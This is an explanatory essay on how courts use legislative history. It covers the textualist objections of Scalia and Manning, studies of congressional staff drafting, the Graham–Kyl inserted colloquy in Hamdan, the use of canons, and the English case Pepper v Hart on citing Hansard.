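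He adds that the judge should read this imaginary author in light of what both Congress and the public knew. Few citizens have seen a House report, so a judge who relies on one is eavesdropping on a conversation between legislators. Speeches and news coverage would be better sources for a judge who wants to look beyond the text, because citizens are more likely to have seen them. This approach is sensible for a criminal statute or a sign in a park, but less convincing for a technical statute that mainly concerns an agency whose officials may have helped write the report.

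Textualists cannot rule out legislative history merely by doubting that a legislature has a collective intention. Manning (2015), a leading textualist, observes that most of textualism's rivals share these doubts. A purposivist can agree that Congress had no view about a disputed point and still read a committee report to learn what problem the statute addressed. To exclude the report, textualists need an argument about its legal authority.

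### The enactment objection

Scalia set out his theory in the essay *Common-Law Courts in a Civil-Law System* (1997). He first described how judges make law when no statute applies: they work out the best rule, then pick a way through the earlier decisions that leaves them free to impose it. Scalia thought this a bad model for applying statutes. In a democracy, he argued, elected officials should make the law, and people should be able to know the rule before they act. A judge who makes the rule afterwards also knows which party will benefit. In his view, legislative history gives judges much the same freedom, because they can choose from it as they choose from precedents.

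Scalia's constitutional argument is narrower. He wrote in a 1993 opinion, "We are governed by laws, not the intentions of legislators." Under Article I of the Constitution, a bill becomes law only if both chambers pass it and present it to the President, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Committee reports and floor speeches do not go through this process. In Scalia's example, both chambers have passed a bill banning the sale of certain technology to a foreign country, and the President supports it but has not yet signed it. Someone who sells the technology before the President signs acts lawfully, although everyone knows what Congress and the President want.

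Manning (1997), in *Textualism as a Nondelegation Doctrine*, gave the argument its most developed form. If courts treat committee reports as authoritative whenever a statute is ambiguous, the committee that writes the report settles what the statute means. Members of Congress know this, so they can pass a vague text and leave the committee to fill in the details. In effect, Congress has delegated part of its lawmaking power to a few of its own members, who can use it without the agreement of both chambers and the President.

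Congress also delegates questions to federal agencies, and courts allow this within limits. Because an agency is outside Congress, legislators give up some control over the answer. They can keep that control, and avoid the work of enacting an answer, by leaving the question to a committee instead. The Supreme Court rejected a comparable shortcut in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), striking down a procedure that let one chamber cancel an executive decision without passing a new law.

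Justices John Paul Stevens and Antonin Scalia disagreed about this in *Bank One Chicago v. Midwest Bank & Trust* (1996). Stevens wrote that members of Congress are busy and reasonably rely on trusted colleagues, so courts should treat the drafters' intent as that of Congress as a whole. Scalia replied that Congress cannot delegate its power in this way, and quoted John Locke's remark that a legislature has the power to make laws but "not to make legislators".

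Bell (2000), in *R-E-S-P-E-C-T*, thinks textualists are trying to discipline Congress for how it has chosen to organise its work. He finds this odd, since the same judges usually defer to Congress about its own procedures, even when someone claims a statute passed improperly. He would have courts read legislative history as Congress's public justification for a statute, and hold Congress to it. But deference is a weak answer to Manning, who argues that Article I limits what Congress may choose. The President also has to agree to a law, and Congress's arrangements with its committees do not bind him.

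### Evidence and authority

Defenders of legislative history reply more convincingly that a judge can use a report as evidence of what the law means without treating the report as law. McGreal, in *A Constitutional Defense of Legislative History*, points out that no text has a definite meaning without some context. A "Keep off the grass" sign is about walking if it is on a lawn and about drugs if it is on the wall of a rehabilitation clinic. Textualists also rely on context that was never enacted as law, such as dictionaries.

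Manning's argument explains why a textualist might accept dictionaries but reject committee reports. Congress does not write dictionaries, so it cannot use them to make law without a vote. The argument shows that textualists can be consistent, but it only rules out giving reports *authority*. A judge who weighs a report against the text and other evidence, and is prepared to find it mistaken, is not letting the committee decide what the statute means.

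In practice, though, evidence can become authority. If courts nearly always adopt the committee's reading of an ambiguous phrase, a lawyer advising a client has to treat the report as though Congress had enacted it, even if judges call it only evidence. This is especially worrying when a report supplies a detail that nobody could have inferred from the text, such as a numerical threshold or a list of exceptions. *Holy Trinity* is an extreme case, because the Court in effect inserted the word "manual" after the committee had deliberately left it out.

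There also has to be some fact for the report to be evidence of. It can be good evidence of how people used a word, or of the problem that prompted the bill. But using it to show what Congress decided about the disputed point requires an answer to Radin. Doerfler's partial reply is that Manning separates the text too sharply from the drafters' understanding of it. If the meaning of words depends on what their speaker intended, a vote for the text is partly a vote for what its drafters meant. This helps only if the drafters count as speaking for Congress, which Doerfler himself doubts.

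### Earlier versions of the text

Textualists do freely use one kind of historical record, the text of earlier statutes. In *Nichols v. United States* (2016), a registered sex offender had moved from Kansas to the Philippines without telling the Kansas authorities. An earlier federal statute had explicitly required offenders to notify the state they were leaving, but Congress replaced it with one that omitted this requirement. Justice Alito, writing for a unanimous Court, relied partly on this change to hold that Nichols had not broken the federal law.

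Scalia and Garner defended this practice in their treatise. They argued that earlier statutes are part of the context of a new one, and that courts can presume all the legislators had those earlier statutes in mind when they voted. Justice Neil Gorsuch has similarly distinguished the record of "enacted changes" from statements by legislators who hoped to win in court what they could not get into the statute.

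Krishnakumar (2022), in *Statutory History*, examined whether the Supreme Court keeps to these limits by studying 574 statutory cases from the first thirteen and a half terms under Chief Justice Roberts. She defined statutory history as covering both amendments to existing statutes and earlier drafts of a bill. The Court used it in 15.7% of the cases, or about 90. Justices of every school relied on it, and the most committed textualists cited it more often than they cited traditional legislative history. She sorted the Court's inferences into several types, such as treating a change of wording as a change of meaning, or treating the rejection of a proposal as a decision against what it would have done. Nearly two-thirds of the inferences conflicted in some way with the limits that textualists had set.

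*Arizona v. United States* (2012) is one of her examples. Arizona had made it a crime for immigrants in the country unlawfully to seek work. The Court held that federal law displaced the state's rule, partly because Congress had considered criminal penalties for these workers in the 1980s and rejected them. But a rejected proposal, like a committee report, is not enacted law. Members may reject a proposal because they oppose it, think the bill already covers the point, or have run out of time.

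The two-thirds figure covers the whole Court, so it does not measure textualist hypocrisy. Justice Anthony Kennedy, who wrote *Arizona*, was not a committed textualist. Still, Krishnakumar finds that Scalia and Gorsuch also relied on material Congress had never enacted.

Their defence works for amendments to existing law, but not for drafts and rejected proposals. The old and new texts of an amended law both went through the full process, so comparing them does not give a committee any power. The comparison also survives the collective-intention objection, if the judge asks what a reasonable reader would infer from the change rather than what Congress was thinking. But even an enacted change can be hard to explain. Congress may drop a phrase to change the law or to tidy up the wording, and a committee report may be the only document that explains which. Krishnakumar argues that a judge who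 sees the change but refuses to read the explanation has to speculate, which gives the judge more power. She would prefer textualists to consult other legislative background, at least to check their inferences.

### Debates about the Constitution

Many textualist judges are also originalists, who hold that the Constitution has the meaning its words had for the public when it was adopted. They often look for this meaning in the debates of the people who wrote and ratified it. A note in the Harvard Law Review, *The Incompatibility of Textualist and Originalist Approaches to Legislative History*, argues that relying on these debates is inconsistent with rejecting committee reports.

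Its main example is *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), in which the Supreme Court ended race-conscious university admissions. The majority quoted several congressmen's speeches on the Fourteenth Amendment to show what the amendment's supporters were trying to achieve. Thomas, concurring, quoted more of these speeches, along with others about a civil rights bill of 1875, several years after the amendment's ratification. Yet in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), Thomas, Alito and Gorsuch had refused to join the Court in relying on a Senate report, reasoning that the law is what Congress enacted, not what it intended.

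Originalists can defend the distinction in several ways, and some of the defences are better than others.

Scalia said he used the framers' writings only as evidence of how well-informed people of the time understood the words. This is consistent with his views on statutes, because he and Garner accepted floor debates for the same limited purpose. But this justification does not cover the speeches in the admissions case, which the Court used to establish the amendment's aims.

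Another defence is that the people who wrote the founding-era records did not expect courts to read them and cannot add to them now, whereas congressional staff can still write a report to influence a judge. The Harvard note accepts this difference. The difference also strengthens the case for treating the records differently under Manning's theory, since the founders can no longer delegate power to themselves. But old records can be misleading too. The *Federalist* essays were propaganda for ratification, and Madison later revised his notes of the Constitutional Convention. Judges can also choose the passages they like. In the admissions case, the dissenters found speeches and statutes from the same period that supported the opposite reading.

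Some originalists argue that the Constitution is often so vague that judges need help from outside the text. Kavanaugh made this argument in *United States v. Rahimi* (2024), where he wrote that without precedent a judge has to rely on either history or policy, and that history is less subjective. But the argument also applies to statutes, many of which are just as vague. The note cites one that requires "decent, safe, and sanitary dwellings". If history is better than a judge's policy preferences for interpreting "equal protection", it is presumably better for interpreting "decent" as well.

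The least convincing defence is that the framers have a special authority in American political life. That might justify quoting Madison, but the congressmen quoted in the admissions case were mostly obscure. Congress also only proposed the amendment, and the states had to ratify it. A speech in Congress is therefore, if anything, a weaker guide to the views of all the adopters than a committee report is for an ordinary bill.

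The note suggests that textualists should accept legislative history when it shows the "mischief", the problem a statute was supposed to solve. Originalists already read constitutional history this way, and a committee has less to gain from slanting its description of a problem than its account of a disputed phrase. This would make textualists more consistent, but it would not settle many hard cases. In the tariff case, the Justices used the same committee reports to describe the statute's background and still disagreed about what the statute meant.

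## Are the records manipulable or unrepresentative?

In the tariff case, Justices read the same reports and reached opposite conclusions. Such disagreements give textualists a practical argument against reading the reports, which does not depend on whether a legislature can have an intention. Critics claim that staff write the records and few legislators read them, that insiders plant statements to influence courts, and that judges cite whatever supports the result they want. We can check these claims about behavior against evidence, though the evidence is patchy.

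### Reports that legislators do not read

Critics often quote an exchange on the Senate floor on 19 July 1982. William Armstrong, a senator from Colorado, asked Bob Dole, who chaired the Finance Committee, whether courts should take guidance from the committee's report on a tax bill. Dole said he certainly hoped so, but he had not written the report, could not say offhand whether any senator had, and was still reading it. The committee had not voted on the report, and Armstrong pointed out that senators could not amend it even if a majority disagreed with it.

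Antonin Scalia, then an appeals judge, quoted the exchange in *Hirschey v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (1985), a case about legal fees for people who win against the federal government. His colleagues had remarked that a new House committee report "ratifies" an earlier ruling of theirs. Scalia doubted that the chamber that passes a bill ever becomes aware of the details in a committee report. Courts deferred to those details, so committees wrote more of them, and he feared the result was "a system of committee-staff prescription".

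He had a better objection to this report. The committee was commenting on words that an earlier Congress had drafted and the new bill re-enacted unchanged. Yet the bill did amend the same section on a point as small as changing an "and" to an "or". If Congress had wanted to settle a question that divided the appeals courts, it could have changed the words.

The Dole exchange is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Armstrong asked his questions to make a point, and they concerned one report. Dole also said that he was present while the staff wrote the report and had worked carefully with them, which is roughly what we would expect of a committee chairman.

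Scalia renewed the attack as a Supreme Court justice in *Blanchard v. Bergeron* (1989). A jury had awarded $10,000 to a man who said a sheriff's deputy had beaten him in a bar. The man had promised his lawyer 40% of whatever he recovered, or $4,000. But a federal statute allowed the court to order the losing side to pay "a reasonable attorney's fee", and he asked for more than $40,000. The Supreme Court had to decide whether the private agreement capped the fee award.

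Justice Byron White, writing for the Court, held that the fee agreement did not cap the award. He relied partly on a 1976 Senate committee report, which endorsed a list of twelve factors from an earlier decision, *Johnson*, and named three trial-court decisions that had "correctly applied" them. *Johnson* contained a sentence in favour of a cap, but the three decisions treated a fee agreement as only one factor. White doubted that Congress had embraced that sentence, since Congress had pointed to the three decisions.

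"Congress is elected to enact statutes rather than point to cases," Scalia answered. He was confident that few members had read either chamber's report, and that none had decided that three trial court decisions should prevail over a sentence in *Johnson*. The House committee had not mentioned the three decisions. He believed a staff member had added the citations, at worst at a lobbyist's suggestion, mainly to influence judges.

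Scalia gave no evidence about who inserted these citations. He said only that anyone familiar with the drafting of reports would know. But he made one good inference from the document itself. A member deciding how to vote would have needed to know what the twelve factors were, and the committee cited *Johnson* without describing them. A citation like that is useful mainly to lawyers and judges. (He agreed with the result, so the report probably made no difference to the fee.)

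### Who writes the records

Abbe Gluck and Lisa Bressman surveyed 137 congressional staff who draft legislation, from both parties and both chambers, for *Statutory Interpretation from the Inside*, published in two parts in 2013 and 2014. Most of them, Republicans as well as Democrats, regarded legislative history as the most important guide to a statute after its text. They trusted committee and conference reports more than floor statements.

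The survey is good evidence that the people closest to a bill take its reports seriously, but weaker evidence that the reports are accurate. The respondents help produce these documents and have reason to think well of them, and staff who agreed to take part may differ from those who did not. The survey also covered drafters, whose confidence in a report does not show that the members who voted shared their understanding.

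Judges and scholars had argued for decades about what "staffers" put in the record without finding out which staffers wrote which parts. For *Legislative History in the Modern Congress*, Cross (2020) interviewed thirty congressional staff, who between them had held 84 positions, and found that different people write different records for different reasons. The table gives his results, with the records ranked by how much he thinks courts should trust them.

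| Record | Who mainly drafts it | What that person's job is for |
|---|---|---|
| Committee report | The committee's legislative staff | Developing policy |
| Statement by the head of either party's side of a committee, on the committee's own subject | The committee's legislative staff | Developing policy |
| Other members' statements at hearings and committee drafting sessions | The member's own legislative staff | Partly policy, partly re-election |
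| Other floor statements | The member's communications staff play a large part | Publicity and re-election |

Cross reasons that an accurate account of a legislative deal must come from someone who understands the subject, knows what the deal was, and has a professional reason to describe it correctly. Committee staff best meet all three conditions. Communications staff meet them least, and they increasingly write floor speeches as strings of short remarks for social media. A committee report is less likely to be shaped this way because it is long, is issued in the committee's name, and is poorly suited to television.

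Unlike the usual ranking, Cross's gives a bill's sponsor no special place and puts hearings above most floor statements. The disagreement about hearings is smaller than it looks, because Cross ranks what the members say there, not the testimony of outside witnesses.

Cross also found that the minority party's committee staff regularly review reports before publication. Both sides of the old debate had assumed that only members could catch a misleading passage. If the other party's experts read every report, a staffer will find it much harder to insert a misleading passage unnoticed.

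This is probably the strongest reply to Scalia's complaint about unsupervised staff, but it is incomplete. A reviewer from the other party will object to a partisan slant but may not notice or care about a technical point that the parties don't dispute, such as a citation to three obscure trial-court decisions. Cross's interviewees, whom he chose for variety rather than at random, described normal practice, and people who had planted a passage for a lobbyist would be unlikely to volunteer it. Cross also describes an institution that took shape after the 1970s, so his findings don't show that older reports, such as those of 1941 in the tariff case, are reliable.

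The evidence so far suggests that Scalia was right that members generally do not write the reports, but that he drew too strong a conclusion from this. Members do not write most of the statutory text either. Professional drafters do much of that work, and many members vote on a bill without reading it through. The vote still gives the text an authority that the report lacks, but an expert who helped negotiate a provision may be a better source on its purpose than a senator who skimmed it.

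Ignoring reports would probably also do little to limit the influence of staff and lobbyists. Bell notes that defenders of legislative history argue that refusing to read it may not change that influence at all. A lobbyist who can get a sentence into a report can try to get one into the bill instead, although this is harder because other members can see the sentence, move to delete it, or vote against it.

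### The Graham–Kyl colloquy

Senators sometimes put an agreed explanation of a bill on the record by holding a scripted conversation, known as a colloquy. In December 2005 two Republican senators, Lindsey Graham and Jon Kyl, published a colloquy that had never taken place.

The bill contained the Detainee Treatment Act, which barred courts from hearing Guantánamo Bay prisoners' habeas corpus petitions, the usual way to challenge a detention. One prisoner, Salim Hamdan, already had a case before the Supreme Court about the military commission that was going to try him. If the bar applied to pending cases, the Court could not decide his. The Act provided only that the bar would "take effect on the date of the enactment", while some of its other provisions expressly covered pending claims.

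Carl Levin, a Democrat who had negotiated the final wording with Graham, said that the bar did not apply to pending cases. In the *Congressional Record* (2005) for 21 December, he listed three earlier versions that would have covered them: the original amendment, a draft of the compromise, and a proposal from the House. His side had objected to that language each time, and Congress had left it out.

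The Graham–Kyl colloquy appeared in the *Record* for the same day. It ran to fifteen pages, with conversational flourishes, and in it the two senators agreed that the bar covered Hamdan's case. They then filed a Supreme Court brief citing the colloquy as evidence of what Congress intended, and the Justice Department cited it too. In a radio interview carried by WPSU (2006), the journalist Emily Bazelon explained that the colloquy was so useful to the government because the rest of the legislative history consisted mostly of Democrats saying that the Act did not apply to Hamdan.

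According to Slate, a senator makes such an insertion by signing a statement, writing "live" on it, and getting the other senators' routine consent to put it in the *Record*. The *Record* marks some inserted statements with a bullet or underlining, but not those labelled "live". In their brief, the senators told the Court that the *Record* is presumed to reflect live debate unless it has these marks. Hamdan's lawyers answered with the television recording of the debate, in which neither senator appears. John Dean, once President Nixon's White House counsel, criticized the brief in a column titled *Senators Kyl and Graham's Hamdan v. Rumsfeld Scam* (2006).

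In *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006), the Supreme Court held, five to three, that it could hear the case. Justice John Paul Stevens argued mainly from the text, since Congress had expressly applied other parts of the Act to pending cases but not the bar on jurisdiction. Congress had also rejected wording that would have applied the bar to those cases. In a footnote, he set the colloquy aside because the senators seemed to have inserted it after the debate, and noted that Kyl had referred in it to the "now-completed" bill. According to a press report reposted by Political Stuff (2006), they inserted it minutes before the Senate's final approval, so on either account no senator heard it before voting.

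Scalia, dissenting, thought it made no difference whether a senator delivers a speech to an empty chamber or inserts it into the record afterwards, since either way it shows one senator's opinion. His point is fair about most floor speeches, but less so about a sponsor's remark to an opponent who is listening and can answer.

Kyl had already defended himself in the *Congressional Record* (2006) for 9 February. He denied that anyone had misled the Senate, and pointed out that two Democrats, John Kerry and Harry Reid, had published statements that the amendment would not strip the courts of jurisdiction. Both Democrats referred to the Senate's November vote on the amendment in the past tense, so they too had apparently added their remarks afterwards. Although his own colloquy also dated from December, Kyl dismissed much of that month's commentary as "the usual effort by the losers of legislative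 battles to rewrite legislative history".

Legislators on both sides have planted statements in the record. Scalia cites another example, a supposed floor speech from 1971 whose wording shows that nobody delivered it. According to the blog Out of the Jungle (2006), the House later tightened its rules, in the 1990s, so that members could correct only small errors and the *Record* would show later additions in a different typeface.

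Nobody seems to know how often planting succeeds. The colloquy failed, but it was unusually easy to catch because the case was famous, a camera had recorded the debate, and Hamdan's lawyers had strong reason to check. In a dispute over a minor tax provision, the other side might never look. Later in 2006 Congress passed a new statute that expressly applied the bar to pending cases, which is the solution Scalia would have recommended.

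### Statements that are costly to fake

Some scholars accept that legislators plant statements but argue that courts should learn which ones to trust. Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast, social scientists known jointly as "McNollgast", made this argument in articles published in 1992 and 1994. They treat a statute as a bargain. Its strongest supporters usually lack the votes to pass it alone, so they must weaken the bill to win over moderates. The moderates' terms are therefore part of what the legislature agreed to.

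Suppose two of the park's five councillors want to keep out everything with wheels, and two want no rule at all. The fifth will support the ban only if cyclists can carry on as before. The first two therefore cannot pass a rule that covers bicycles, and they would be foolish to tell the fifth before the vote that the ban does so. After the vote they can say it freely, and a court that quotes them will conclude that the rule covers bicycles.

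McNollgast therefore want judges to ask how much a speaker stood to lose by making a false statement. Keen supporters lose little by overstating a bill's reach in a speech that no moderate will read, and opponents lose little by predicting disaster. A floor manager who misdescribes a bill to a wavering colleague risks losing the vote, or the colleague's trust on later bills. A supporter who concedes that the bill does not do something he would have liked is more credible still.

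Victoria Nourse draws similar advice from Congress's procedures. In *A Decision Theory of Statutory Interpretation* (2012), she tells judges to start from the final words and work backwards to the point at which Congress chose them, because what members said about an earlier version may have nothing to do with the text that passed. She also tells judges not to rely on statements by opponents who lost, since they did not help to choose the bill's meaning. Nourse doubts that a fixed ranking of documents is much use, because a committee report may explain wording that the chamber later replaced.

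The colloquy fairly clearly fails these tests. Graham and Kyl risked nothing by publishing it, since nobody could contradict it before the vote, and both men wanted the Court to drop the case. Levin's statement of 21 December has some of the same faults, because he too had a stake in the case and the wording was fixed by then.

Levin's earlier remarks are better evidence. On 14 November, the evening before the Senate voted on the compromise, he said on the floor that "the Supreme Court jurisdiction in Hamdan is not affected." Graham and Kyl could have objected, and Kyl's later account of the debate mentions no direct reply from either of them. The original amendment had passed by 49 votes to 42, with Levin against it, and the version he negotiated passed by 84 to 14. The compromise would have passed without his vote, but the larger majority voted for terms he had helped to set.

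Kyl answered that Levin had also said the Act's new standards of review would apply in pending cases. Kyl took this to mean that those cases could continue only as the narrower kind of appeal that the Act created. He also cited Arlen Specter, who warned on the day of the vote that the amendment would take away the Supreme Court's jurisdiction. Nourse would discount this warning because Specter was urging senators to vote no. Kyl's reading of Levin is at least possible, and no test of sincerity can rule it out, but the deleted wording about pending cases makes it unconvincing.

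The method is hard to apply because judges have to work out whose votes mattered, often decades later and with only the lawyers' briefs to help. A member whose vote was needed may also exaggerate what she won in return for it. If courts announced that they trusted reluctant moderates, legislators would soon start to feign reluctance. Still, making a false statement before the vote to someone who knows the bill and can object will always be riskier than quietly inserting text into the record.

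### Looking for one's friends

Judges can also mislead by citing selectively from a record that nobody has manipulated. Scalia gave the standard version of this complaint in *Conroy v. Aniskoff* (1993), crediting it to Harold Leventhal, an appeals judge who used to compare using legislative history to looking over the guests' heads for one's friends at a crowded cocktail party.

The case was about an Army officer who failed to pay three years' tax on land in Maine, which the town then sold. Owners normally have a limited time to recover such land by paying what they owe. A federal statute provided that a period of military service "shall not be included" in this time. The town argued that the statute protected only those whose service had made it harder to pay, and this man was a career officer who had owned the land for over a decade.

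All nine Justices sided with the officer. Stevens, writing for the Court, called the text unambiguous, and then added that the "complete legislative history" confirmed it. Scalia thought the opinion should have stopped at the text. To show why, he had a law clerk search the same history for evidence on the other side, and the clerk found plenty:

- In 1917 the committee chairman who presented the first version of the statute praised it for leaving judges discretion instead of protecting every soldier automatically.
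- In 1942, when Congress added the words about recovering land, the member in charge of the bill agreed that a man who earned more in the forces than in civilian life would get none of its benefits.
- In 1948 a Senate committee described an extension of the statute as covering people who served under the new draft law, which did not apply to career officers.

Scalia added that every court he knew of that had relied on the legislative history rather than the plain text had ruled against career officers. The government had also taken that view until shortly before the case.

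Stevens replied that the clerk had proved his point. Several sections of the statute expressly require a soldier to show hardship, so Congress knew how to give judges discretion and had not done so here. This is a good argument from the text, but it does not explain away the 1942 exchange, in which the member in charge answered a direct question before the vote. That exchange is strong evidence by most of the tests above, and the Court left it out, so the complaint about friends was justified in this case.

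One case cannot show that judges generally behave like this, or that they behave better without legislative history. In *Liberal Justices' Reliance on Legislative History* (2008), James Brudney and Corey Ditslear examined more than three hundred majority opinions on workplace law that eight liberal Justices wrote between 1969 and 2006. If judges use legislative history mainly to reach results they like, these Justices should have cited it most when they ruled for workers. Instead, they were less likely to rule for employees in opinions that relied on legislative history than in opinions that did not.

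The finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that judges use legislative history only to reach the results they want. One explanation is that the history constrained the Justices, because the committee reports showed compromises with employers that the text left unclear. But the study examines opinions, which do not show what changed anyone's mind. A liberal Justice who had already decided to rule for an employer may have cited the reports to reassure colleagues or readers that the result was Congress's choice. The sample also covers only one area of law and leaves out conservative Justices, who may differ in which legislative history they choose to cite.

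### Whether canons are harder to select

A judge who stops using legislative history still has to interpret unclear words, and will probably turn to canons of construction. These are rules of thumb for reading legal texts, such as that every word in a statute should be given effect and that the statute should be read as a whole. If judges can pick among canons as easily as among committee reports, excluding the reports will do little to restrain them.

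In a 1950 article, the law professor Karl Llewellyn listed 28 canons alongside 28 opposing ones to show that a lawyer could find a respectable rule for either side. Some of the paired canons don't really conflict, because one states a general rule and the other an exception. But even a single canon can support either side. In *Conroy*, the town relied on the principle that a judge should read a statute as a whole, and argued that the whole statute was about hardship. Stevens accepted the principle but drew the opposite conclusion.

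In an earlier study of the Court's workplace cases, *Canons of Construction and the Elusive Quest for Neutral Reasoning* (2005), Brudney and Ditslear concluded that Justices often used canons to support results they favoured, and that conservative Justices sometimes used them to avoid evidence of what Congress had wanted. Gluck observes that today's textualist Justices are split over some of the canons that work as presumptions about policy. She also thinks that the search for ordinary meaning may leave judges freer to decide for themselves, because ordinary people do not read federal statutes.

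Some canons also rest on inaccurate assumptions about how Congress drafts. Gluck and Bressman's respondents said they often repeat themselves on purpose, to make sure they cover everything or to satisfy someone who wants a particular word in the bill. A judge who insists that each of those words add something new is looking for a distinction the drafters never made.

Nobody can plant a canon in a particular bill, and a lawyer can learn the main canons without searching seventy-five years of debates. Scalia complained in *Conroy* that clients have to pay for that research even when the text is clear. But a selective quotation from a public record is fairly easy to expose, as his clerk demonstrated. It is harder to show that a judge has picked the wrong canon, because there is no larger document to compare it with. The evidence gives little reason to think that judges choose among canons more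 neutrally than they choose from legislative history.

### What makes a record more reliable

If selection is a problem with every method, courts do better to grade the records than to trust or ignore them all. The features below often conflict, and a record need not have all of them to be worth reading. It deserves more trust to the extent that:

- its author made it before the adopters decided, and the date and wording are authentic;
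- the adopters knew about it, or at least had a real chance to read it and object;
- the author understood the subject and knew what the parties had agreed;
- the author wrote it mainly to inform the people deciding, and not to influence a later court or attract publicity;
- a false statement would have cost the author something, such as a vote or a colleague's trust, or the author conceded a point against their own interest;
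- someone with opposing interests checked it before publication;
- it comes from the people who shaped the final terms or whose support was needed, and not from those who lost;
- it addresses the disputed words in the form in which the adopters approved them;
- changes between the drafts point the same way;
- the passage still supports the same conclusion when someone reads the rest of the record.

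## How do courts in Britain and other countries use parliamentary records?

For more than two hundred years, English judges refused to read parliamentary debates, so they did not have to decide how much weight to give them. They relaxed this ban in 1992, in a case about school fees, and have since worked hard to limit the exception. Australian and Swedish courts use such records more freely, partly because of how those countries make their laws.

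### The exclusionary rule

Lawyers call the English ban the exclusionary rule. It probably dates from a judgment of 1769, but judges did not always follow it. In 1862, for example, Lord Westbury inferred what Parliament intended from its decision to remove words from a bill. Judges once extended the ban to the official reports that lead to legislation, but later allowed those reports again as evidence of the "mischief", or problem, that a statute was meant to fix.

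In *Pepper (Inspector of Taxes) v Hart* (1992), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court as well as the upper chamber of Parliament, relaxed the rule against using parliamentary debates to interpret statutes. Lord Browne-Wilkinson, who gave the main speech, found four reasons for the rule in earlier cases. The first was the constitutional principle that Parliament makes law by enacting words and the courts decide what those words mean. Lord Wilberforce had said that judges who deferred to somebody else's explanation would be "merely a reflecting mirror". The second was that citizens need to be able to find the law in a text that they or their lawyers can get hold of. The last two were practical. Lawyers would have to read all the debates in *Hansard*, the official record of Parliament, at their clients' expense, and they would seldom find anything useful, because members rarely debate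 the questions that reach the courts.

Two official inquiries, in 1969 and 1975, found good arguments in principle for relaxing the rule, but advised against it for practical reasons.

Some judges read *Hansard* despite the ban on using it. Lord Denning once relied on his own research in it, and a lawyer protested on appeal that he would have cited other passages had he known. Lord Griffiths admitted in *Pepper* that he had often looked at it, though only to check that his reading of a statute did not conflict with Parliament's express intention. This practice is a strong argument against a total ban, because a lawyer cannot answer evidence that the judge has read in private.

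### The teachers' tax bill

Malvern College, a private school, let its staff send their sons there for a fifth of the normal fee. Nine teachers and the bursar disputed the tax charged on this benefit for three years in the 1980s. Under the Finance Act 1976, an employee paid tax on the cost of such a benefit, minus anything the employee had paid towards it. The Act defined the cost as "any expense incurred in or in connection with its provision", including "a proper proportion" of any expense that related partly to other things.

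The boys filled places that would otherwise have been empty. The teachers argued that the relevant expense was the marginal cost, which is the extra the school spent on food, laundry and stationery for their sons. The Inland Revenue, the tax authority, argued for the average cost, which is each boy's share of everything the school spends, including salaries and buildings. Suppose a school spends £3 million a year on 600 boys, and a teacher pays £1,000 for his son, who adds £800 to its bills. The teacher owes no tax on the marginal basis, because he has paid more than £800. On the average basis, the cost is £5,000 and he pays tax on the remaining £4,000.

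The wording can have either meaning. The phrase "a proper proportion" favours the Revenue, but the Revenue's method gives strange results. If a railway ran at a loss, an employee who travelled free would pay tax on more than the price of a ticket.

Five judges first heard the case without looking at *Hansard*, and four of them favoured the Revenue. When the judges later learned that Parliament had discussed the point in 1976, they arranged a second hearing before seven judges.

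The government's original bill contained a clause taxing employees on the price the public paid for the same service. Airline and railway staff would have paid tax on the full fare, and there were strong objections. Robert Sheldon, the Financial Secretary to the Treasury, told the committee examining the bill that he was withdrawing the clause and that these employees would pay tax on the cost to the employer. Members then asked him about one group of workers after another. He explained that an empty seat costs an airline nothing. When a member asked about teachers whose children attended their schools at reduced fees, Sheldon answered that the cost "would be very small indeed in this case".

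Sheldon's phrase "the cost to the employer" is as ambiguous as the Act. His meaning is clear only because he called the cost "very small". At a school that makes no profit, the average cost is close to the full fee, so he must have meant the marginal cost. Lord Browne-Wilkinson also had some evidence that members relied on these answers, because they withdrew amendments and did not raise the matter again.

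The House of Lords decided, by six to one, that courts may use parliamentary material of this kind if it meets three conditions:

- the legislation is ambiguous or obscure, or leads to an absurdity;
- the material consists of statements by a minister or other promoter of the bill, with any other parliamentary material that a court needs to understand them;
- the statements are clear.

All seven judges found for the teachers. Three of them, including Lord Browne-Wilkinson, said they would have found for the Revenue without *Hansard*, so it probably changed the outcome. Sheldon's statement was also much better evidence than most American floor statements, because he was answering the exact question in dispute before the vote, had officials to advise him, and was conceding that his own tax would raise very little from people in the teachers' position.

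The government objected that Article 9 of the Bill of Rights of 1688 forbids any court to "question" what members say in Parliament. Lord Browne-Wilkinson replied that a court does not question a minister's words by giving effect to them. Because Article 9 also applies to any "place out of Parlyament", the government's reading would also stop newspapers from commenting on debates.

Lord Mackay, the Lord Chancellor, would have found for the teachers on the text alone, but he dissented on the use of *Hansard* because of the cost. He argued that almost every dispute about a statute involves a claim that it is ambiguous, so lawyers would have to search the debates in practically every case to learn whether they contained anything relevant. Lord Browne-Wilkinson accepted that many lawyers would search for a "crock of gold" and not find one. But he thought judges could limit the expense by penalising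 those who cited irrelevant material, and he noted that Australia and New Zealand had relaxed the rule without any evidence of complaints. Penalties don't really answer Mackay's objection, because much of the cost comes from searching, which lawyers must do before they know whether there is anything to cite.

### Holding ministers to their word

Academic lawyers soon criticised the decision. *Below the Surface* (Brudney, 2007) lists articles against it by J.H. Baker in 1993 and Scott Styles in 1994. The critic who most influenced the courts was Lord Steyn, a judge in the House of Lords. He first attacked the reasoning in a lecture in 2000 and restated his view in Sydney two years later. Steyn (2003) argues in *The Intractable Problem of The Interpretation of Legal Texts* that *Pepper* reached the right result for the wrong reason.

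Steyn's main point is that a minister speaks for the government, not for Parliament. A minister's explanation shows what the government would like the law to be. Members cannot vote for a bill while recording that they disagree with the explanation, and many vote as their party's whips tell them to, so their silence is little evidence that they agree with it. Ministers also often speak in poor conditions. Lord Hayhoe recalled giving his first speech as a Treasury minister in the early hours of the morning, on a subject he knew nothing about. He read out a prepared reply that was meant for something else. The opposition spokesman congratulated him on dealing with the point so well, and he learned of the mistake from his office afterwards.

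Sheldon also spoke only in the House of Commons, and Steyn asks how his statement could show the intention of both chambers. This objection is good in general but weaker here, because the House of Lords does not amend tax bills.

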